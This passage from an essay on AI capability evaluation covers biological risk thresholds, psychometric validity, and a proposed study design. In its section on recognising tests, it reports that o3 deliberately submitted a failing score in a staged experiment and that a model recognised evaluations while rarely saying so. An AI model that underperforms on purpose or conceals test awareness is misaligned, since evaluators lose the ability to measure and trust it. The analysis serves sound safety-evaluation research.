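| ProtocolQA | Laboratory skill, written answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | Unwritten know-how, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Unwritten know-how, written answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counted three of the four tests as passed and, as a precaution, treated Astra as High. The third pass depends on how OpenAI counted refusals. On that test's 60 questions, Astra's scores amount to 38 right answers and 16 refusals or partial answers, and it needed 10 of those 16 to count as successes to reach the threshold. OpenAI counted all 16, which is sensible when the aim is to avoid missing a danger, but the resulting 90 per cent is an upper limit on Astra's score.

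These four tests form a small multitrait-multimethod matrix, with two abilities each tested in two formats. With scores from enough models, an analyst could check whether laboratory skill scores correlate across formats, or whether only the multiple-choice scores correlate with each other. Astra's scores alone aren't enough to check this. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers often do too little to check whether benchmarks are valid.

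At the Critical threshold, a model would help an expert create a dangerous new kind of threat, or would complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI used four tests in which models predict experimental results, such as how a change to a protein affects its function. Astra fell short on all four, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical.

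This conclusion depends on the bottleneck being real. If nobody could create a new threat without the design skill, failing at design would be enough to support the conclusion, regardless of the model's planning ability. But OpenAI also names creative ideation as a bottleneck, and the four tests don't cover it or test carrying an engineering project through from start to finish. The Frontier Model Forum warns that experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and that attackers might combine two models with different strengths so that neither model's weakness stops them.

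A low score can also come from a fault in the test. On one of the biology tests that OpenAI is retiring, Astra scored 0 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. OpenAI found that some unfinished versions of the model had inferred a hidden feature of the test from the name of a setting. Both findings are reasons to doubt that the test measures biological design well.

### Absolute levels instead of rankings

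A developer needs to know whether one model is above a fixed level, and a correlation doesn't show where that level is. An employer choosing among candidates doesn't have this problem, because they only need to know who is likely to do the job best.

A change that helps every model equally leaves the correlations between tests unchanged, but it can push all the models over a threshold. A better harness can be such a change. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of software flaws of one type. With a better harness, the same model exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent with several attempts. For this reason, OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

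The threshold is also uncertain. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI set it at the 80th percentile of 12 experts, so it depends heavily on the scores of two or three people. For three of the four Critical biology tests, OpenAI says setting a threshold is difficult, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. An employer ranking candidates can ignore this error, because a badly placed pass mark doesn't change their order.

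Employers mostly care about typical performance because they need someone who does the job well every day, but an attacker may need only one success. If a model succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 92 per cent. An average score that would disqualify a job candidate may therefore be high enough to worry a safety evaluator, provided that failed attempts require few resources and don't alert the target.

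### Three failed tasks and a fourth that matters

In this invented example, a developer wants to know whether a model can plan an intrusion into a company's network. The evaluators test its planning on delivery routing, factory repair scheduling and a board game, and it does badly on all three. It would have succeeded on a fourth task that they left out, a realistic simulated network in which it starts with one stolen password and has to reach the payroll database.

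How surprising this is depends on the model-by-task interaction. Suppose that scores on every task average 0 across models, with a standard deviation of 1. The model scores −1 on each of the first three tasks, and a score of 0 on the fourth would be dangerous. Before any testing, the chance that the model reaches that level is 50 per cent. If scores follow a bell curve and any two tasks correlate at ρ, then after the three failures

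$$\text{expected fourth score} = -\frac{3\rho}{1+2\rho}, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - \frac{3\rho^2}{1+2\rho}$$

The table uses two ratios of interaction variance to variance in overall strength, one from the twelve models in the tournament of generated card games and the other from the US government assessment centre.

| Ratio taken from | Interaction divided by overall strength | Correlation between tasks | Expected fourth score | Chance of reaching the dangerous level |
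|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 0.34 | 0.75 | −0.90 | 6% |
| Assessment centre | 3.4 | 0.23 | −0.47 | 31% |

With the smaller interaction, the three failures are fairly reassuring. With the larger one, they reduce the risk only from 50 to 31 per cent. Even ten failures with the same average score would leave it at about 21 per cent. The 6 per cent figure is probably too optimistic here, because a network intrusion has much less in common with a board game than the card games have with one another.

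If the evaluators had run the fourth task and seen the model succeed, they would have known, without needing a theory of planning, that this model with this harness can break into a network like this one. A large interaction would limit what they could conclude about other networks, but it wouldn't invalidate this result. The realism of the task matters a great deal, because they could have inferred very little about intrusions from success at the board game. Even a realistic test may exaggerate the danger because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a controlled study removes some of the obstacles that attackers face, such as obtaining materials or working out what to aim for.

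Relative assessments also depend on the interaction. Suppose a new model is one standard deviation weaker overall than an older model that the developer judged safe. The chance that the new model is nonetheless better at a particular dangerous task is 11 per cent with the card-game ratio and 35 per cent with the assessment-centre ratio. The Frontier Model Forum recommends choosing benchmarks that correlate strongly with performance in specialised domains, which would help. It also advises consulting experts about models that have improved in a risky area without improving generally.

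The Frontier Model Forum suggests that highly variable performance on similar tasks may indicate a problem with the assessment. In a particular case it may, so a broken tool or a badly worded prompt is worth checking for. But assessor disagreement explained little of the unevenness at the US government assessment centre. An evaluator who treats all uneven results as error could discard the best evidence that failure on some tasks does little to predict performance on others.

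### Tests for early warning signs

Developers want to know about a dangerous ability before a model has it. Barnett and Thiergart, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, identify two premises that safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe) often rest on. The first is that a model that doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't use it to cause harm. The second is that evaluators will see precursors, easier abilities that appear first, in time to act.

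The second premise can fail in two ways. The gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability may be so small that a model acquires both between one round of tests and the next. Or there may be no gap, because a third factor, such as a new training method, produces both at once.

A high correlation between the precursor and the dangerous ability does not rule out either failure. Suppose both depend entirely on a model's general strength, so tests of the two rank every model identically. If models become dangerous at a strength of 4 but pass the precursor test only at 5, the precursor test gives no warning. Evaluators need to know which ability appears first and how large the gap is. They can estimate both from earlier models, but a new training method might change the order or the gap.

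The gap between a model's ability and a threshold can close quickly. In early September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra below High in AI self-improvement, the category in which long-range autonomy probably matters most. By mid-November it had rated the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, High, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). GPT-6.2 Sol, released at the same time, stayed below the threshold. To allow for such changes, Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies mitigations before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. How early it has to apply them depends on how close the model is to that level, which is hard to measure.

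### Work samples or traits

Some evaluators would say that they do not need a planning trait. They treat each test as a work sample, much as Sackett and Dreher recommended for assessment centres. Experts work out how an attack would happen, evaluators build a realistic version of it, and they learn what they need to know from the result. In a threat simulation, for example, novices might attempt a sequence of laboratory steps with or without an AI model, and the difference in their success rates measures the model's contribution. If someone thinks of a new route to harm, the evaluators can add another simulation.

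This approach works best in cybersecurity, where evaluators can use the same browsers and operating systems that attackers would target. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, it could also rule out some misuse, if evaluators were better than attackers at finding routes to harm and at getting the most out of the model. Evaluators might outperform amateurs, for instance by testing a version of the model without safety training that outsiders can't obtain. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, and think it would be much harder to meet against a state.

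One reason to measure a trait is that evaluators can't list every route a model might take. OpenAI's second condition for Critical refers to novel strategies, and evaluators can't write simulations of strategies no one has thought of. A misaligned model acting on its own could also choose a route its evaluators had overlooked. A developer's argument that such a model is safe because it plans badly holds only if planning is a trait.

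Employers who wanted dimension scores found that needing a trait doesn't mean it exists. But evaluators who favour work samples often rely on a trait too, because even threat simulations often use proxies, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. When OpenAI treats predictions about a harmless protein as evidence about designing a pathogen, it assumes that skill at the first task carries over to the second.

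Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that current evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on ability because someone may always find a better way to use the model. They are right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but that standard is too strict for making decisions, since nobody seriously fears that GPT-2 could break into a hardened browser. When a model scores far below a threshold on many different tasks, even a fairly large interaction between model and task leaves little risk that its ability exceeds the threshold. The results are least reassuring when a model scores just below the threshold on a few similar tasks, and developers' hardest decisions are mostly about such models.

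OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an aspiration the company is building towards. For a model that OpenAI places below a threshold, such a case would need an estimate of how well OpenAI's tests predict performance on other tasks, based on models that have attempted both the tests and those tasks.

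## How AI models differ from human test takers, and what a decisive study needs

To estimate how well one set of tasks predicts another, researchers need scores from many models on both. Psychologists worked out how to make these estimates with people. AI models are harder to study this way in some respects and much easier in others.

### Few models, and many of them related

The 633 candidates at the US government assessment centre could be treated as independent cases, but AI models come in families. A developer releases several sizes of a model and then newer versions, usually with similar training data and methods. Two models from one family tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so testing the second adds less information than testing an unrelated model would.

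Suppose the scores of any two models in a family correlate at r. For estimating correlations between tasks, a family of k models is worth roughly this many unrelated ones:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r^2}$$

If r is 0.7, a family of five models provides about as much information as 1.7 unrelated models, and 60 models from 12 such families provide about as much as 20. An analyst who treats all 60 as independent and finds a correlation of 0.60 between two tasks would report an interval from 0.41 to 0.74. The correct interval is about 0.22 to 0.82. It includes the same-trait correlations from all three invented patterns at the start (0.25, 0.60 and 0.80), so the study could not rule out any of them.

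In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychological tasks to 54 open models, which came from only 23 families. They allowed for this by resampling whole families, as Desai and colleagues did.

Models from different developers can also be alike. The Decoder's *The curse of knowledge means smarter AI models aren't better at understanding* describes a study in which models judged how difficult test questions are for people and agreed more with one another than with the human data. A weakness that every model shares doesn't affect correlations between tasks, but if models barely differ, small errors determine how they rank. *Personality Without Persons?* reports that differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the variance in their scores on personality questionnaires.

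AI models can train on tens of thousands of examples, far more than a job candidate could practise on for an in-tray exercise. This training can create a task effect if it covers one kind of problem, or something like a general factor if it covers many.

Small samples also limit the choice of statistics. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations based on six benchmarks, across 18,000 conditions. They found that the classical methods of fitting item response models could become unworkable on large benchmarks, while the faster methods could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve.

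### Harness, effort and repeated runs

An evaluator has to decide what counts as the test taker, because the same AI model can be given different tools, notes and limits on how much it can reason before answering. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and concluded that nobody yet knows how much of the ability to finish them comes from the model and how much from the harness. They report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

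Hou and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning before answering matters too. In one task, the model sees a series of letters and indicates whether the current letter matches the one two places earlier. Of the 32 models that met a minimum standard, only three reached an accuracy of 0.80 (averaged over matches and non-matches, so that guessing scores 0.50), and they were the only three in the study that reasoned at length before answering. These three may differ from the others in other ways, so a better test would run one model at several levels of reasoning effort.

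For a safety decision, the test taker should be the strongest system someone could build around the model. For a study of traits, it makes more sense to treat harness and effort as conditions and run every model under the same set of conditions. Counting each setting as a separate model would make the sample look larger than it is.

Unlike a human candidate, an AI model can repeat a task with no memory of earlier attempts. The evaluator can therefore run each task many times to separate uneven ability across tasks from luck. Suppose the model-by-task interaction has a variance of 0.30 and variation between runs adds another 0.30. With one run per task, the interaction variance appears to be 0.60. Averaging over ten runs per task reduces the run-to-run variance to 0.03, which the evaluator can estimate from the spread between runs and subtract.

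*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) split its 30 runs in half, looking for factors in the first 15 and checking them in the other 15. This protects against factors that arise by chance in particular runs, but not against peculiarities of those 25 models, because the same models appear in both halves.

### Recognising the test

Job candidates know they are being assessed, and they try to work out what the assessors want. Psychologists call skill at this the ability to identify criteria. A candidate who guesses that a role play is about listening will make a point of listening, so the rating partly reflects the guess. Someone who guesses well in every exercise will get better ratings on everything. If the right guess is obvious in one exercise and not in another, the difference in ratings will look like a task effect. I wouldn't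 call all of this error, since employees also have to work out what a manager wants.

 The British distribution company removed much of the guesswork by describing the dimensions to candidates in advance.

An AI model may not know whether it is being tested. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, in measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An evaluator who counted these disclosures would have missed most of the recognition and might have thought it was falling. The 80 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that judged every interaction to be a test would score 100 per cent.

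Recognizing a test affects a model's capability score only if the model then behaves differently. In a 2025 experiment that O'Brien describes, OpenAI and Apollo Research gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. A low score can therefore hide an ability, but one staged case is weak evidence of how often that happens in ordinary tests.

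Models may also give socially desirable answers. *Projective Psychological Assessment of Large Multimodal Models Using Thematic Apperception Tests* (2026) cites research suggesting that models, like people, do this more when they detect that they are being evaluated. *Personality Without Persons?* compares models before and after instruction tuning and suggests another explanation, that the tuning itself shifts answers in this direction whether or not the model detects a test.

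Evaluators can treat a model's recognition that it is being tested as a method effect and measure it. They would need two versions of each task with the same rules and difficulty, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary work. If recognition changed some models' scores more than others', it would distort rankings as well as absolute scores.

### Human and AI scores compared

The same test may make different demands on a model and a person. In Hou and colleagues' digit task, models repeated 75 per cent of nine-digit lists correctly, compared with 33 per cent for people. When repeating three digits backwards, models scored 61 per cent and people 96 per cent. The digits stayed visible to the models, so their nine-digit score does not measure memory.

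Hou and colleagues also checked whether tasks that psychologists group together, such as two tests of working memory, correlate more strongly with each other than with other tasks. Among 345 people who took five of the tasks, correlations within a group were on average 0.16 higher than correlations between groups, while among the models they were 0.02 lower. The two working-memory tests correlated at 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. Unreliable scores can't explain this difference, because the models' scores had reliabilities of at least 0.97.

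These figures suggest that the human groupings don't apply to models, but the 95 per cent interval for the gap of 0.18 runs from −0.10 to 0.37, which includes zero. Hou and colleagues also tested whether the groupings helped predict the scores of families left out of the analysis. The groupings reduced the prediction error by 3 per cent, with an interval that included zero, and about 15 per cent of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well.

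Studies using questionnaires suggest the same. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three language models on two personality questionnaires and concluded that the traits may not exist in the models. In *Personality Without Persons?*, four of the five standard personality traits merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites earlier research in which models' answers did not reproduce the structure expected of human respondents, and evidence that rewording a prompt can shift the scores substantially.

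The fixed-question format may be part of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that scored the values expressed in models' free-form writing instead of their answers to fixed questions. The results largely reproduced the structure that psychologists expect of human values. Personality questionnaires are also poor evidence about planning, because a model can describe itself in any way without having to do anything.

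### Why correlations need a theory

Even if planning scores from four tasks correlate, a researcher still has to explain why what they share should be called planning. Counting factors won't explain this. Zhu cites one analysis that found three factors in 29 models' scores on 27 tasks, and another that found eight in 60 models' scores on 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding factors.

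Freiesleben compares three accounts of what makes a test valid. On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, planning ability must exist inside the model and cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben thinks this standard is too strict, because researchers who study models' internals have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as adding numbers. On the inferential account, a test is valid if evidence supports how people interpret and use its scores. He objects that this account does little to help define planning.

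Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network of relations between constructs. Critics say psychologists have never specified those relations precisely enough. He replies that this is partly because it is hard to get the same people to take dozens of tests, whereas it is easy to give dozens of tests to the same model.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that it is an error to treat a model's performance on human tests as strong evidence of human-like traits. Freiesleben would still start from a theory of human abilities, partly because readers will understand words such as "reasoning" in their human sense anyway. The two positions are compatible if researchers use the human theory only to make predictions and drop the ones that fail.

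To predict whether a network of correlations will hold after a change in training, safety evaluators need some idea of what causes the correlations, even if nobody can identify a planning mechanism inside the model.

### A proposed matrix for language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. It treats each answer as a point in a space, whose axes for political questions could be economic and social views. The evaluator changes the wording, the language or the length of the conversation and measures how far the answers move. One of the framework's nine measures, the Paraphrase Instability Score, is the average distance between a model's answers to reworded versions of a question and the centre of those answers.

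The three proposed traits are instability, position (where the answers are centred) and coverage (how wide a range of views they include). Earlier studies measured similar properties in models, and the scores could help check whether a planning result depends on the wording of the task. To test whether the scores reflect three separate traits, as proposed, researchers would need to measure several traits by the same methods. The framework's table assigns each method to only one trait, so it doesn't allow Campbell and Fiske's comparison between different traits that share a method.

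The framework also excludes formal logic, arithmetic and computer code, because changing one character can reverse the result. Many plans also fail if one step is wrong, so a study of planning needs a different design from the one Sakhawat and colleagues propose for studying opinions and consistency.

### Three traits in four settings

The missing study would score planning, anticipating opponents and adapting after setbacks in four settings that have little in common:

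- a delivery network with a rival firm
- a contract negotiation held in conversation
- a card game with hidden cards, played repeatedly against the same opponent
- a simulated computer system that the model must keep running while an automated opponent interferes

Every setting includes a setback that the evaluators control, such as a closed road or a withdrawn offer. All three traits can therefore show themselves in all four settings, and two methods score each one:

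| Trait | Score from a program | Score from graders |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Result of carrying out the model's opening plan in a simulator | Do the steps fit together and allow for likely problems? |
| Anticipating opponents | Accuracy of the model's stated probabilities for the opponent's next move | Does the reasoning give the opponent plausible aims and options? |
| Adapting after setbacks | Share of the best result still possible that the model achieves | Does the model notice the setback and change the right parts of the plan? |

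The graders should not know which model they are grading or how the run ended. The program's scores also need checking, because they may reflect a model's preference for a particular label. When Hou and colleagues asked 54 models to bet one or two sweets on their answers, 37 always made the same bet. A later check with relabelled options suggested that many of the 37 preferred one label. Evaluators should therefore vary the order and labels of any options.

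Graders should score each trait from different runs. If they score all three traits from one run, a lucky start raises all three scores and looks like a task effect. Assessment centres could not avoid this problem, but with AI models, separate runs only take more computing time. With four settings, five problems per setting and six runs of each problem, each model would need 120 runs, and graders could use two of the six runs for each trait.

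The models should all have been released within about six months of each other, so that general progress doesn't create agreement between the scores. They should all be run with the same harness and effort level, and some should also be run with a second harness to show how much the choice of harness matters.

### Which results would mean what

The design gives 24 scores per model. The main analysis would use only correlations between a program's score and a grader's score, so that a shared scoring method can't inflate them. As in the invented example, the average correlation between scores that share neither trait nor setting estimates general ability's share of the variance. Subtracting that average from the average correlation between scores that share only a trait estimates the trait's share, and doing the same for scores that share only a setting estimates the setting's share.

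| Conclusion | Trait's share | Setting's share | General ability's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate traits | Above 0.10, and larger than the setting's | Any | Any |
| Traits with stronger task effects | Above 0.10 | Larger than the trait's | Any |
| Task effects | Below 0.10 | Above 0.10 | Any |
| One general ability | Below 0.10 | Below 0.10 | Above 0.50 |

The 0.10 limit is a judgement about how large a trait must be to be useful, and researchers should set it before they see any scores. By these rules, the US government assessment centre would count as a case of task effects, because the dimension's share was about 0.01 and the exercise's was about 0.35. If all three shares were small even though repeated runs gave consistent scores, even general ability would poorly predict performance on new tasks. If an interval crossed a limit, the result would be inconclusive.

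The analyst should also report the results for each trait separately, because planning might carry over between settings while anticipation does not.

### How many models

The margins below come from a rough calculation. It assumes that general ability accounts for 20 per cent of the variance, the trait for 10, the setting for 30 and everything else for 40. It treats the average of the two scoring methods as a single score.

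| Independent models | Margin for the trait's share (0.10) | Margin for the setting's share (0.30) | Margin for the difference (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.14 | ±0.24 | ±0.27 |
| 20 | ±0.09 | ±0.16 | ±0.18 |
| 50 | ±0.06 | ±0.10 | ±0.11 |
| 100 | ±0.04 | ±0.07 | ±0.08 |

Ten models would not be enough to show that the setting matters more than the trait. Twenty would barely be enough, but would suffice if the true pattern were as clear-cut as the invented trait and task patterns. About 50 would give usable intervals. The models must be independent, so 50 releases from a dozen developers would fall well short.

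Six months of releases are unlikely to include 50 unrelated models. Researchers could combine several release windows and compare each model only with others from its own window, but the same developers would keep appearing. Researchers could also make their own test takers by training copies of a small open model on different, randomly chosen settings. If practice at planning deliveries improved planning in the negotiation more than it improved anticipation there, that would be causal evidence for a planning trait, though the result might not hold for the largest models.

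### What the scores should predict

Even a clear trait pattern would not show whether planning scores are useful outside the study. The researchers should therefore choose in advance an outside outcome to compare the scores with. A good one would be success in a fifth setting, a realistic project lasting many hours. A different team would run the project with its own harness, and specialists in the field would judge the results. For a safety study, the setting could be the simulated company network from the earlier example, run under secure conditions.

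The analyst would first predict that outcome from each model's average over all 24 scores, then add the model's planning score as a second predictor. The planning score should improve predictions for models from developers the analyst left out when fitting the formula. It should also help more than the anticipation score does when the project depends mostly on planning.

Zhu describes a similar earlier study, which tested whether benchmarks for particular occupations predict scores on the professional tasks in GDPval better than general benchmarks do. The occupational benchmarks predicted the scores better or equally well in most comparisons, but the study had only ten models. Researchers would need about 48 independent models for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.40 between planning scores and the outcome after controlling for general ability, and about 86 if the correlation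 were 0.30.

Showing that a structure improves prediction can therefore require more models than finding the structure. Hou and colleagues checked this by simulating scores with groupings about as strong as those found in people. The true grouping did better than at least 95 per cent of random ones in 97 of 100 simulations, but the improvement in prediction was clearly above zero in only 26.
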